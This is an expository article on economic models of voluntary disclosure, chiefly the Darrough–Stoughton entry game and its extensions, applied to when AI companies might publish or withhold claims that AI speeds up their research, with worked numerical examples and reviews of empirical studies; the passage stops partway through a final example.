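# Entry-threat models of disclosure applied to AI research speedup claims

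## Why companies disclose or withhold what they know

If a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) finds that its own AI systems have sped up its research, it must decide how much to say publicly. The news may lead investors to value the company more highly, but it may also convince other firms that the market is worth entering. Economists and accounting researchers have studied these choices since the early 1980s, mostly with models of a hypothetical firm that has private information. In 1990, Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton built one such model around the threat of entry.

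A *speedup claim* is a company's public statement about how much AI accelerates its own AI research and development. The claim is a *voluntary disclosure* if no rule requires the company to release that information. An *incumbent* is a company that already sells frontier AI models (the most capable available), and an *entrant* is one still deciding whether to compete at the frontier.

The *capital-market gain* from disclosure is the rise in a company's valuation, or the fall in its cost of funds, when investors learn good news. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the theory, gives two reasons why managers might care about today's valuation as well as long-run profit: the company may plan to sell new shares to fund its operations, or to use its shares as payment in a merger. Both reasons could apply to AI companies, which need a great deal of outside money. Researchers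 interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) most often cited dependence on investors and revenue as the reason AI companies would release advanced models publicly, but their answers concerned products rather than statements about research speed.

A company weighs this gain against the *proprietary cost* of disclosure, the profit it loses because competitors act on what it disclosed. AI companies do cite such costs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they publish, quotes one developer that withheld the amount of computation behind its models. The developer said it feared that the figure, combined with other technical details, would give competitors an idea of its methods. This explanation doesn't measure any loss, and a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same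 one.

As of December 2026, no paper on the preprint server arXiv appears to apply an entry model of disclosure to AI companies, though there may be one on SSRN, where many accounting and finance researchers post working papers. Two papers come closest. *Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (2025) extends the general theory of disclosure and entry to firms that may enter several markets. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) measures what large American companies tell investors about their use of AI. Applying entry models to speedup claims therefore means deriving predictions from results about generic firms. From here on, such predictions are labeled "derived."

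### Unravelling

The classic result is that if disclosure had no cost, companies could not gain by publishing good news and keeping quiet about the rest. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. When he says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. When he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

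The same reasoning applies to a company and its investors. Suppose the company's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the company knows it. Suppose also that the company wants the highest price investors will pay today.

1. If the company would stay silent whatever its value, silence carries no information, and investors pay the average, 0.5.
2. A company worth more than 0.5 then does better by publishing its value. Silence now comes only from companies worth less than 0.5, and investors cut the price of silence to 0.25.
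3. Companies worth between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing too. The price of silence falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on towards zero.

These steps need not take any time, because investors who reason through them can go straight to the conclusion. No price above zero for a silent company can last. If investors paid P, every company worth more than P would disclose, and those still silent would be worth only P/2 on average. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* proves the general result without assuming that all values are equally likely. In this process, which economists call *unravelling*, outsiders read silence as bad news until every company discloses.

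Milgrom reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to report everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the many facts available. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the salesman reports his most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. By analogy, an AI company might measure its research speed in twenty comparable ways and publish the three most flattering figures. A sceptical investor should assume that the other seventeen are no better than the lowest of those three.

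Unravelling requires outsiders to know that the company has the news. In Milgrom's basic model, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Disclosure must also be free and truthful, and truthfulness is harder to ensure for a speedup claim than for a claim about a box of apples. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check after the sale, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no one can check because "best" has no definite meaning. Speedup claims could fall anywhere between these two (an inference from Grossman's contrast). Outsiders can test a company's report of how long a specified task took with and without AI, but a claim that its research is "twice as fast", with no defined measure, is closer to the doctor's boast.

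Some evidence suggests that loose talk about AI is common. Karasan examined 26,279 passages about AI in the regulatory filings of companies that belonged to the S&P 500 share index at some point between 2017 and 2025. The share of passages that described AI in actual use fell from about 26% in 2017–2022 to about 13% in 2023–2025, even though their number rose. Most of the growth in AI passages came from general or uncertain statements. The passages are about using AI and mostly come from companies that do not build it, and Karasan did not test whether they were true. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) makes the stronger argument that generative AI has made impressive technical narratives so easy to write that investors can no longer tell capable companies from incapable ones by what they publish. If that is right, investors would discount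 a speedup claim that comes without evidence, and publishing one would only weakly separate good companies from bad ones.

### What a cost of disclosure changes

Companies plainly do keep things to themselves, so theorists looked for whatever stops the unravelling. Robert Verrecchia's answer, in a 1983 model that followed related work by Boyan Jovanovic, was a fixed cost of disclosure, *c*. It could stand for the expense of having someone verify the news or for a proprietary cost. A company now publishes only if its value minus *c* is at least what investors pay for silence. The result is a threshold, T, above which companies disclose and below which they do not. It solves

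T − c = average value below T.

A company worth exactly the threshold value T does equally well whether or not it discloses. It loses c by disclosing, which leaves it with T − c. If it doesn't disclose, investors pay the average value of companies below T. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, only companies worth more than 0.2 disclose.

A company worth 0.15 would keep 0.05 if it published, but it gets 0.1 by staying silent. A company worth 0.3 would keep 0.2, so it publishes. Investors value silent companies correctly on average, at 0.1. They treat silence as bad news, but the least valuable companies can't profit by publishing. As the cost of publishing rises, more companies stay silent. Half do at a cost of 0.25, and all do at 0.5.

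In this model, disclosure is also wasteful for the company itself. Before it learns its value, a company that will follow the threshold rule with c at 0.1 expects to end up with 0.42, which is the mean value of 0.5 minus a disclosure cost of 0.1 that it pays four times out of five. With a binding promise never to disclose, it would expect 0.5. Smith notes that the company would prefer to make that promise. However, it rarely can, and once it has good news it is again tempted to publish.

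*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure is costly. In its model, where the lowest possible company value is zero, all companies can disclose as long as the cost never exceeds the value of the company paying it. The fixed cost of 0.1 does not meet this condition, because disclosing would leave companies worth less than 0.1 with a negative value.

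If the cost of disclosure is instead a tenth of the company's value, the best company still loses 0.1, but the worst loses almost nothing. If investors paid P for a silent company, the silent companies would be those worth less than about 1.11P, and their average value would be about 0.56P. Investors would be overpaying, so the price would fall and more companies would disclose, until even the least valuable did. The outcome therefore depends on which companies bear the cost as well as how large it is. This matters when the cost comes from a competitor's reaction, which may well depend on how good the news is.

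### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is news

A company may also stay silent when disclosure would carry no proprietary cost. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but leave future earnings unchanged. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any news. A manager with no news cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has none.

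The possibility that a company has no news can let many informed companies hide bad news. Suppose values are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure is free, and there is a one-in-two chance that a company has learned nothing. The silent companies are then those without news, worth 0.5 on average, and those with news below the threshold T, worth T/2 on average. Investors pay the average value of all silent companies. A company at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when that average equals T, which happens at about 0.41. Informed companies worth less than 0.41 stay silent because investors then pay 0.41 for them. Even when the chance of having no news is only one in ten, the threshold is about 0.24, so roughly the worst quarter of informed companies can hide.

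In Dye's model, the company withholds only news that is worse than average. In a model with a fixed cost of disclosure, companies may also withhold moderately good news. At a cost of 0.3, for example, every company worth less than 0.6 stays quiet. Companies disclose the very best news in both models, unless the fixed cost is so high that no company discloses anything.

Smith suggests using the cost model where managers obviously have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts that they must file with regulators. He considers Dye's model a better fit for research results that arrive at unknown times, such as those of clinical trials. Speedup claims share features of both cases (this is again an inference). Outsiders can safely assume that a frontier AI company uses its own models in research, but it is harder for them to tell whether the company has measured the effect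 carefully. Measuring it is difficult enough that "we do not know" is a believable answer. If such measurements became routine, that answer would be less believable, and investors would infer more from a company's silence.

### The missing competitor

The main defect of the fixed-cost model for studying an AI company and its possible rivals is that it leaves out the rivals. The cost *c* is a fixed number, and nobody in the model reads the disclosure and decides to build a competing product, so the model cannot explain who would react to a speedup claim or why. Verrecchia listed the reliance on a cost imposed from outside the model among the main concerns about the early work, including his own. Bertomeu and colleagues add that the true cost probably depends on facts such as whether competitors can easily copy the company's technology, and that disclosure may even benefit the company by discouraging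 competitors.

Entry models derive the proprietary cost of disclosure from a potential entrant's decision instead of assuming a number for it. The entrant reads what the incumbent has published, or notices that it has published nothing, and compares its expected profit with the cost of entry. Disclosure has no proprietary cost if the entrant would have made the same choice without it.

Verrecchia reports the criticism that once we know that a disclosure cost is proprietary, modeling how it arises adds little. He also points out that the results of such models are fragile. Some predict that more competition leads to more disclosure when the competitor has yet to enter the market, while others predict that it leads to less when the firms already compete. Smith similarly complains that the predictions depend so heavily on the assumptions that researchers find them hard to test.

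The fragility of entry models is a real problem, so any prediction about AI companies has to begin by specifying who the competitors are and what they would learn. The objection that these models add little is less convincing. In a model with a fixed disclosure cost *c*, the companies with the best news are always the most eager to publish it. In an entry model, an incumbent may prefer to withhold excellent news because an entrant can respond to it.

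## The Darrough–Stoughton entry game

*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) replaces the fixed disclosure cost with a potential competitor. The incumbent's public statements reach both investors and the entrant, so it cannot inform one without informing the other. 上枝, in *裁量に基づく経営者の情報開示*, a Japanese survey of disclosure theory, describes this as a tension between what the company wants investors to know and what it wants a rival to know.

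### The players and their moves

The game has an incumbent with private news, investors who value the company, and one potential entrant. The news is either good or bad. Entry lowers the incumbent's profit.

1. Investors and the entrant share a *prior*, the probability they give to good news before any disclosure.
2. The incumbent learns which kind of news it has.
3. It publishes the news or stays silent. Like Grossman's apple seller, it may withhold the truth but may not lie.
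4. The entrant sees the disclosure or the silence, revises its estimate, and decides whether to enter.
5. Investors value the incumbent, allowing for what they expect the entrant to do.

The *entry cost*, K, is what the entrant must spend to compete. Let b be the probability that the entrant gives to good news once it has seen what the incumbent did. It enters if

b × (profit after good news) + (1 − b) × (profit after bad news) ≥ K,

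where both profits are what it would earn in the market before subtracting K.

The incumbent weighs the capital-market gain from publishing good news against the *harm from entry*, D, the value it loses if the entrant comes in. The two conflict only if the news is *common news*, which is good for both the incumbent and its competitors. The usual example is strong demand for a product that several companies could sell. A large research speedup would be common news if it came from a method that anyone could copy (derived). News of a lead that nobody else could copy might deter entrants, which would give the incumbent a second reason to publish it.

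### What Darrough and Stoughton found

Smith summarises the results in terms of the prior and the entry cost. When the prior is optimistic or the entry cost is fairly low, there is a *full disclosure equilibrium*, in which outsiders learn all the private news. The entrant will probably come in whatever the incumbent does, so withholding news doesn't protect the incumbent, which may as well disclose and get the higher valuation.

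When the prior is pessimistic or entry is expensive, the entrant's decision depends on what the incumbent publishes. Two other stable outcomes then become possible. In a *nondisclosure equilibrium* the incumbent reveals none of its news, and in a *partial disclosure equilibrium* it reveals some.

The result about optimism follows because silence helps the incumbent only if an uninformed entrant would stay away, and an entrant who already thinks the news is probably good does not need confirmation to enter. The result may seem backwards because a company that everyone expects to do well gains little by confirming it.

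### A worked example

This example is simplified, and its numbers are not from Darrough and Stoughton. Without entry, the incumbent is worth 100 if its news is good and 60 if it is bad. Entry reduces either value by D = 30. Before paying K, the entrant earns 20 if the news is good and nothing if it is bad. The prior is 0.4, and the incumbent wants the highest price investors will pay today.

With these numbers, the entrant comes in if it puts the probability of good news at K/20 or more. An incumbent that publishes good news therefore attracts entry at any K up to 20, and investors pay 100 − 30 = 70 for it. An incumbent that publishes bad news keeps the entrant out and is worth 60. The value of a silent company depends on which companies stay silent and how the entrant responds. If every company stayed silent, investors would pay 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 without entry and 46 with it.

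| Entry cost K | Belief in good news needed for entry | Price if all companies stay silent | Price after publishing good news | What companies do with good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 46 | 70 | Always publish |
| 6 | 0.3 | 46 | 70 | Withhold about 64% of the time |
| 12 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | Always withhold |

At K = 4, the prior of 0.4 is high enough for the entrant to enter even without disclosure. Companies with good news are valued at 70 if they publish and 46 if they stay silent, so they publish. Silence can then only mean bad news, and investors value a silent company at 60.

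At K = 12, the entrant enters only if it puts the probability of good news above a much higher threshold, 0.6. If every company stays silent, that probability remains 0.4, so the entrant stays out. A company with good news gets 76 by staying silent and 70 by publishing. A company with bad news gains even more from silence, because investors pay 76 for a business worth 60.

When K = 6, the entrant would come in if every company with good news stayed silent, and the price would fall to 46. But if few of them stayed silent, silence would look like bad news and the entrant would stay out. Suppose that companies with good news withhold it just often enough that an entrant that sees silence puts the probability of good news at 0.3. The entrant then expects to earn 0.3 × 20 = 6, which equals its cost, so it is indifferent between entering and staying out.

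If the entrant always stayed out after silence, silence would be worth 72, and more companies with good news would choose it over the 70 they get from disclosing. The outcome is stable only if the entrant comes in after silence one time in fifteen, which lowers the value of silence to 72 − 30/15 = 70. Of every hundred companies, forty have good news. About 26 of those forty (64%) stay silent alongside the sixty with bad news, so companies with good news make up 26/86, or about 0.3, of the silent group.

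K = 6 also has an equilibrium in which companies withhold good news half the time. The entrant then puts the probability that a silent company has good news at 0.25 and always stays out, so silence is again worth 70. But this equilibrium is fragile. If slightly more companies with good news went silent, silence would be worth more than 70, and still more would go silent until the entrant's probability reached 0.3.

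All of these results depend on the size of D. If entry would cost the incumbent only 20, a company with good news would be worth 80 after publishing, even at K = 12. Silence would be worth at most 76, so the company publishes and accepts the entry that follows. In general, every company stays silent in this example only if two conditions hold:

- The prior is below K/20, so that silence keeps the entrant out.
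- D is at least (1 − prior) × 40, so that the harm from entry is no smaller than the capital-market gain from publishing good news.

At a prior of 0.4, the capital-market gain is 100 − 76 = 24, which is less than a harm of 30 but more than a harm of 20.

The prior appears in both conditions, with opposite effects. At K = 12 and D = 30, raising it from 0.4 to 0.55 makes silence more attractive, because investors now pay 82 for a silent company and the entrant still stays out. At a prior of 0.7, however, the entrant comes in even when companies stay silent. A silent company would be worth 88 without entry but only 58 with it, so both kinds of company would rather publish, and all staying silent is no longer an equilibrium.

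At a prior of 0.7, there is still a partial disclosure equilibrium in which companies withhold good news about 64% of the time (matching the earlier figure only by coincidence) and the entrant enters after silence almost half the time. At a prior of 0.9, companies withhold good news only about 17% of the time. In this simplified version, withholding declines gradually as optimism rises, whereas the published result, as Smith reports it, is full disclosure.

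### Why a greater threat can mean more disclosure

As the entry cost K falls from 12 to 6 to 4, the share of good news that companies publish rises from 0% to about 36% to 100%. A lower entry cost increases the threat of entry, which leads companies to disclose more. This is the source of the prediction, reported in Verrecchia's survey, that more competition leads to more disclosure when the competitor has yet to enter.

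Companies under threat become more open because staying silent no longer keeps the entrant out. They don't publish to deter entry, since in the example publishing good news guarantees it. An incumbent loses nothing by publishing if the entrant would come in anyway, but has reason to keep good news secret if the entrant is hesitating.

The word "threat" can mislead here because it could refer to how easy entry is or to how much damage an entrant would do. Easier entry encourages disclosure, while greater damage discourages it. In the example, raising the damage D from 20 to 30 at K = 12 changes the outcome from full disclosure to no disclosure. Easier entry does not encourage disclosure over the whole range of entry costs, however, because an incumbent whose market nobody could afford to enter has no one to hide good news from.

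Later theory doesn't always agree with the 1990 prediction. Oh and Park (2019) model an incumbent that chooses the quality of its product, then decides whether to disclose it. Potential competition can lead the incumbent to withhold this information, because disclosing it raises the profit an entrant expects.

### More than one possible outcome

The table gives one outcome for each entry cost, but full disclosure is also an equilibrium at K = 6 and K = 12. If outsiders take any silence as proof of bad news, they will pay 60 for a silent company, so a company with good news publishes and gets 70. Only companies with bad news stay silent, so the outsiders' belief is correct. *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types* (Feltham and Xie, 1992) extends Darrough and Stoughton's model to news that comes in degrees, and according to 上枝, full disclosure is always an equilibrium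 in that model too.

Every incumbent would prefer outsiders to be less suspicious. At K = 12, all companies are worth 76 if they all stay silent. Under full disclosure, companies with good news are worth 70 and those with bad news are worth 60. A company that does not yet know its news can therefore expect 76 under silence and 64 under disclosure. The difference of 12 is the expected loss from a 40% chance of losing 30 to entry. The entrant would prefer disclosure, because under silence it misses a net profit of 8 whenever the news is good.

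Smith lists the equilibria in Darrough and Stoughton's model but gives no rule for predicting which one will occur. Theorists often narrow the choice with a *refinement*, an extra condition on what outsiders can reasonably believe. One of the best known, *perfect sequential equilibrium*, applies when a company takes an action that nobody expected. Outsiders then look for a group of companies that would gain from the action if outsiders believed it came from exactly that group. If such a group exists, outsiders should believe the action came from it.

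At K = 12, full disclosure, the equilibrium in which all companies publish even bad news, fails the test. Suppose one company unexpectedly stays silent and outsiders conclude that it could be of either kind. Their belief in good news then remains at 0.4, the entrant stays out and the price is 76. Both kinds of company gain by staying silent at that price, so the outsiders' conclusion is consistent. At K = 4, full disclosure passes because the entrant would enter under the same conclusion, the price would be 46 and neither kind would gain.

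At K = 6, whether full disclosure passes the test depends on whether a group can include only some of the companies with good news. Silence by every company would bring entry and a price of 46, as before. But silence by all the companies with bad news and half of those with good news would be worth 70, which is more than the bad-news companies get by publishing and no less than the good-news companies get. Full disclosure therefore fails the test if such a group is allowed.

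*Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale*, a preliminary draft by Bertomeu, shows that a broad class of truthful disclosure problems has at most one equilibrium that survives a refinement of this family. In the example, though, the basic test leaves a gap because it applies only to unexpected silence. Under full disclosure, a company with bad news gets 60 whether it publishes or not. If such companies stay silent, the test no longer applies, because silence is expected and outsiders are always right to read it as bad news.

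上枝 reports another argument for expecting some silence, from Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 paper about a company facing an opponent, such as a potential entrant or a regulator. Where both full and partial disclosure were possible, Wagenhofer expected partial disclosure, because companies prefer it and because a process of learning would lead to it. The first reason carries over to the example, but the second may not. If investors start out suspicious, companies with good news publish and only those with bad news stay silent. Investors then see their suspicion confirmed, and nobody learns that silence could have been harmless.

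*Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998) reports that laboratory experiments by Ronald King and David Wallin in 1995, with investors and an opponent, supported partial over full disclosure. King and Wallin fixed the opponent's behaviour in advance, so their experiments tested the company's behaviour more than the opponent's.

Ackert and colleagues then let people play both roles, pairing 96 students as managers and competitors over 16 rounds for real money. A manager might learn a production cost of 2, 4 or 6. The manager decided how much to produce and could then reveal the cost to the competitor, who chose an amount next. In sessions where everyone knew that the manager always had the information, the theory predicted full disclosure, but managers stayed silent more often than they disclosed. These experiments had no investors, and the competitor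 was already in the market, so they do not test the entry game itself. But they make it harder to assume that suspicion of silence will lead managers to disclose everything.

### Raising money

So far the incumbent in the example has cared only about today's price. That makes sense for owners who are about to sell the whole company, but most companies that raise money sell only part of it. In Feltham and Xie's version, as 上枝 describes it, the company must raise a fixed sum by issuing new shares. Its manager acts for the existing owners, who keep the rest of the company, so they also care about what it will really be worth.

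This makes silence more attractive to a company with good news. With K = 12 and D = 20, an incumbent that cared only about today's price would publish. Suppose, though, that it needs to raise 19 and that its value of 100 or 60 already includes the money. If all companies are silent, investors value each at 76 and ask for a quarter of its shares in return for the 19. The existing owners of a company that is really worth 100 keep three quarters of it, or 75. If the company publishes instead, the entrant comes in and the company is worth 80. The new investors then get shares worth 19, which leaves the existing owners with 61, so they are better off if the company stays silent.

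In this example, the company withholds good news unless it must raise more than about 63. To raise 70 without publishing, the owners would have to sell about 92% of the shares, and their remaining stake would be worth about 8. If they published, it would be worth 10.

Companies with bad news, by contrast, gain more from silence the more shares they sell, because silence lets them sell at too high a price. An owner with bad news gains 4 from silence when raising 19, and 8 when raising 38.

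Companies that need more outside money should therefore be more likely to disclose good news and less likely to disclose bad news. An AI company that funds large computing projects by selling shares would have a stronger reason to publish a favourable speedup result than one that can fund them from profits (derived).

### Tests on annual reports, banks and technology companies

*The Voluntary Inclusion of Forecasts in the MD&A Section of Annual Reports* (Clarkson, Kao and Richardson, 1994) uses Darrough and Stoughton's theory to study why only some companies publish forecasts. It examines directional forecasts, which are predictions of whether results will improve or worsen, in the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) and elsewhere in annual reports. In the sample, 35.9% of companies included one.

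Among companies with good news, those with greater financing needs were more likely to publish a forecast, and those facing a greater threat of entry were less likely to. Both relationships were reversed among companies with bad news. The financing results match the share-issue example for both good and bad news. The entry result for bad news is hard to explain with a fixed cost of disclosure, which gives a company no reason to publish bad news when a competitor might enter.

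The result on entry seems to conflict with the claim that a greater threat brings more disclosure, yet Clarkson and colleagues describe their data as consistent with Darrough and Stoughton's predictions. The two can be reconciled because a greater "threat" can mean that entry would do more damage or that entry is easier. Companies with good news should publish less if entry would do more damage, or if it has gone from impossible to difficult. They should publish more if entry has become so easy that silence no longer prevents it. A measure of threat that mixes these changes could correlate either positively or negatively with disclosure.

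Even after allowing for both audiences, Clarkson and colleagues found a bias towards favourable disclosure. Only 17.5% of the forecasts pointed to a decline from the previous year's results. The entry game does not explain this remaining bias. One possible reason is that forecasts are harder to verify than the disclosures in the model. Nobody can check a forecast on the day a company publishes it, so an optimistic manager can shade it without telling a provable lie.

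The Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act relaxed restrictions on American banks opening branches across state lines, but states implemented it over several years and to different degrees. *Competition and voluntary disclosure* (Burks, Cuny and colleagues, 2018) used those differences to study how banks already in a market responded to easier entry. This is a more direct test than comparing companies in different industries, because the law changed the barriers to entry and the researchers did not have to infer the threat from the companies' own circumstances.

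Banks facing more competition issued more press releases, as the model predicts when K falls. The releases also became more negative overall, but the change in tone was more positive among banks that were publicly traded or issuing shares than among the others. Burks and colleagues conclude that the banks' main motive was to deter entry with negative information, partly offset by a wish to give investors positive information.

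The entry game can produce this pattern if the incumbent's goals change. If a privately owned bank has no investors to impress and cares only about keeping competitors out, it gains by publishing bad news, which discourages entry. Outsiders then read silence as good news, which is unravelling in reverse, so a bank with good news can't hide it by staying silent, though it might still prefer to. Once the bank also cares about investors, good news becomes worth publishing and the tone of its disclosures should improve (an inference from the model, not a result in the banking study).

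Tone is an imperfect measure of disclosure, however, because a press release can complain about a difficult market without including any fact that a competitor could check. Such complaints are a weak deterrent if entrants discount them. A bank can also exaggerate through its choice of words, whereas incumbents in the model can only disclose the truth or withhold it.

The increase in the number of press releases fits the finding in Li (2010), *The impacts of product market competition on the quantity and quality*, that competition from potential entrants increased the amount companies disclosed, while competition from existing rivals reduced it.

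The study closest to AI in its subject found the opposite for entrants. *Enemies at the Gate* (Pan 2017), a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, examined information technology companies in the United States. Pan measured the threat to each company by how much the words in its product description overlapped with those in the descriptions of all start-ups that had received their first round of venture capital that year. To check the measure, Pan tested whether it was related to the number of close competitors a company had in later years, and to events such as bankruptcies, large layoffs and takeovers within five years.

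Companies facing a greater threat disclosed less. The effect was weaker in highly concentrated parts of the industry, where barriers to entry were higher, and stronger in software and services, where Pan considered proprietary information more vulnerable. A frontier AI company shares features with both groups, since it sells software-like services in a market that is expensive to enter. The dissertation therefore doesn't clearly indicate how strong the effect would be for such a company (derived).

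The threat measure has two limitations that keep this from being a straightforward refutation of the entry game. A company's product description helps determine its threat score, so a vague description might change both its measured threat and its measured disclosure. Pan ran a further analysis to address the possibility that something other than the threat explained the result. The measure also leaves out established companies moving in from other markets, so a large technology company that decided to start training frontier models would not register as a threat.

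Timing may matter more than either problem. In Darrough and Stoughton's game, the entrant has not yet committed to entering, and the incumbent can still deter it by staying silent. Pan's start-ups had already found a product to build and investors to fund it. An incumbent facing them may be too late to prevent entry, but it still has good reason not to help them catch up.

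## Disclosure when news comes in degrees

The two-type game allows only good or bad news, but a research speedup could be 1.2 times, 5 times or anything in between. Some news may therefore be good enough to please investors but not good enough to attract an entrant. Wagenhofer's 1990 model allows for such news, and in one of its equilibria, companies publish slightly good news and excellent news but hide moderately good news and all bad news.

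### An opponent with a trigger

Suijs (1999) restates the model in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*. A company privately learns its own value, which can lie anywhere in a known range, and either publishes the exact figure or stays silent. Investors and an opponent see the same disclosure or silence. The opponent acts if it believes the company's value is at or above a fixed level, the *trigger*, and its action costs the company a fixed amount. When the opponent is an entrant, that amount is the harm from entry, D. A higher entry cost would raise the trigger, because the entrant would need better news to justify entering.

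Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, as in the two-type example, because outsiders may assume the worst about a silent company. The worst assumption can be a value above the lowest. If values run from 0 to 1, the trigger is 0.5 and D is 0.6, a company worth exactly 0.5 ends up with −0.1 after entry, which is less than a company worth nothing has. For every company to publish, outsiders would then have to suspect a silent company of having just reached the trigger.

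Complete silence is never an equilibrium. Suppose every company stayed silent. If their average value were below the trigger, a company worth slightly more than average could publish and raise its price without provoking the opponent. If the average were at or above the trigger, the opponent would act anyway, so a company worth more than average could publish and raise its price without losing anything further. The two-type game allowed complete silence because no company in it had news that was better than average but too weak to attract the entrant.

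### A worked example

Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the trigger is 0.5 and D is 0.4. Let m be the average value of the silent companies. Investors pay m for a silent company if silence keeps the opponent away.

A company below the trigger keeps its full value when it publishes, so it stays silent only if it is worth less than m. A company at or above the trigger loses 0.4 when it publishes, so it stays silent if it is worth less than m + 0.4. The silent companies therefore form two groups, those worth between 0 and m and those worth between 0.5 and m + 0.4.

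The lower group has a width of m and an average value of m/2. The upper group has a width of m − 0.1 and an average value of (m + 0.9)/2. Their combined average must equal m, so

m × m/2 + (m − 0.1) × (m + 0.9)/2 = m × (2m − 0.1).

This simplifies to m² − 0.5m + 0.045 = 0, which has two solutions, about 0.38 and 0.12. The larger one gives these outcomes:

| Company's value | Price after publishing | Price of silence | What the company does |
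|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.38 | 0.38 | Stays silent |
| 0.38 to 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.5 | 0.38 | Publishes |
| 0.5 to 0.78 | 0.1 to 0.38 | 0.38 | Stays silent |
| 0.78 to 1 | 0.38 to 0.6 | 0.38 | Publishes |

A company worth 0.45 publishes because its news attracts no entrant. A company worth 0.7 would be left with 0.3 after publishing, so it stays silent and investors value it at 0.38. A company worth 0.9 publishes because it still gets 0.5 after entry. Companies with bad news also stay silent, which makes it harder for the opponent to identify those with moderately good news. If only the upper group stayed silent, the opponent would know that every silent company had passed the trigger.

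In the second solution, companies stay silent only if they are worth less than about 0.12 or between 0.5 and about 0.52. About 14% of companies stay silent, compared with 66% in the first solution. A company that does not yet know its news can expect to be worth 0.41 in the first solution, 0.31 in the second and 0.30 under full disclosure. These figures support Wagenhofer's argument that companies prefer partial disclosure, although they prefer the first solution much more than the second.

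The gap in published values depends heavily on D. Suijs notes that partial disclosure equilibria are uncommon, and in this example they require D between about 0.35 and 0.5. If D is 0.3, the silent companies are always worth less on average than investors pay, so their price unravels. If D is 0.5 or more, so many good companies stay silent that the average value of the silent companies reaches the trigger.

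This range is narrow partly because the opponent in this model cannot respond to silence at random, unlike the entrant in the two-type game at K = 6. If it could, a gap would also be possible at D = 0.6. The opponent would act after silence about one time in five, and companies worth between 0.5 and about 0.99 would stay silent.

Great harm from entry can also keep the very best news private without any randomness. According to 上枝, this requires the average company to be below the trigger and D to exceed the difference between the best value and the average one. With a trigger of 0.6 and a D of 0.6, only companies worth between about 0.49 and 0.6 publish. Companies worth more stay silent, because even a company worth 1 would be left with 0.4 after entry.

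### Adding a fixed cost of publishing

Suijs's own contribution is to add to this model the fixed disclosure cost from Verrecchia's model. A company pays this cost whenever it publishes, whether or not the opponent acts. Some companies then stay silent, however small the cost. If every company published, the one with the worst outcome would be paying only to confirm what outsiders would have assumed from its silence, so it would rather save the money.

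This result still allows for nearly full disclosure. With a disclosure cost of 0.01, a trigger of 0.5 and a D of 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which only the least valuable 2% of companies stay silent.

The fixed cost matters more because it makes complete silence possible. Suppose publishing costs 0.1, the trigger is 0.55 and D is 0.4. If every company is silent, investors pay 0.5 for each and the opponent stays away. A company just below the trigger would be left with about 0.45 if it published, which is less than it gets by staying silent. A company worth 1 would be left with 0.5 after subtracting the fixed cost and D, so it would gain nothing by publishing. Without the fixed cost, nearly half of all companies would publish even in the equilibrium with the most silence.

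Suijs also finds an equilibrium in which companies hide only middling news. For example, suppose values run from 1 to 2, which keeps all prices positive, with a trigger of 1.5, a disclosure cost of 0.1 and a D of 0.8. Companies worth between 1.5 and 1.7 then stay silent, and all others publish. The opponent acts when it sees silence, because silent companies are worth 1.6 on average. Companies with bad news therefore pay 0.1 to show that they are not worth attacking. Those with middling news cannot avoid the opponent, so they save the cost of publishing.

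Burks and colleagues studied banks that seemed to publish negative information to deter entry. Those banks may have had a similar motive to the companies with bad news in this equilibrium. An AI company could likewise publish a verified but disappointing speedup to discourage competitors (derived). It would do so only if silence would attract them, which requires outsiders to think that silent companies have fairly good news.

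### When nobody else knows the entrant's costs

With a fixed trigger, the company knows exactly how good its news must be to attract an entrant. In Feltham and Xie's model, the entrant has private information about its own entry cost, so from the company's point of view, entry becomes gradually more likely as the news improves.

This change can reverse the pattern. 上枝 describes a version in which company values and possible triggers are both spread evenly over the same range, and entry takes a fixed share of the company's value. In any partial disclosure equilibrium of this version, the company hides the worst and the best news and reveals the rest.

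Suppose, for illustration, that company values range from 0 to 1 and the chance of entry equals the entrant's estimate of the company's value. Entry would take half of the company's actual value. The company must raise 0.17 by selling shares, and it acts in the interest of its existing owners. In one equilibrium, companies worth between about 0.46 and 0.73 publish, and the rest stay silent.

If a company worth 0.9 publishes, it faces a 90% chance of entry, and its existing owners can expect to keep about 0.33. If it stays silent, the chance of entry is about 46%. The owners then have to sell more of the company to raise the same money, because investors value it as an average silent company, but they can expect to keep about 0.36.

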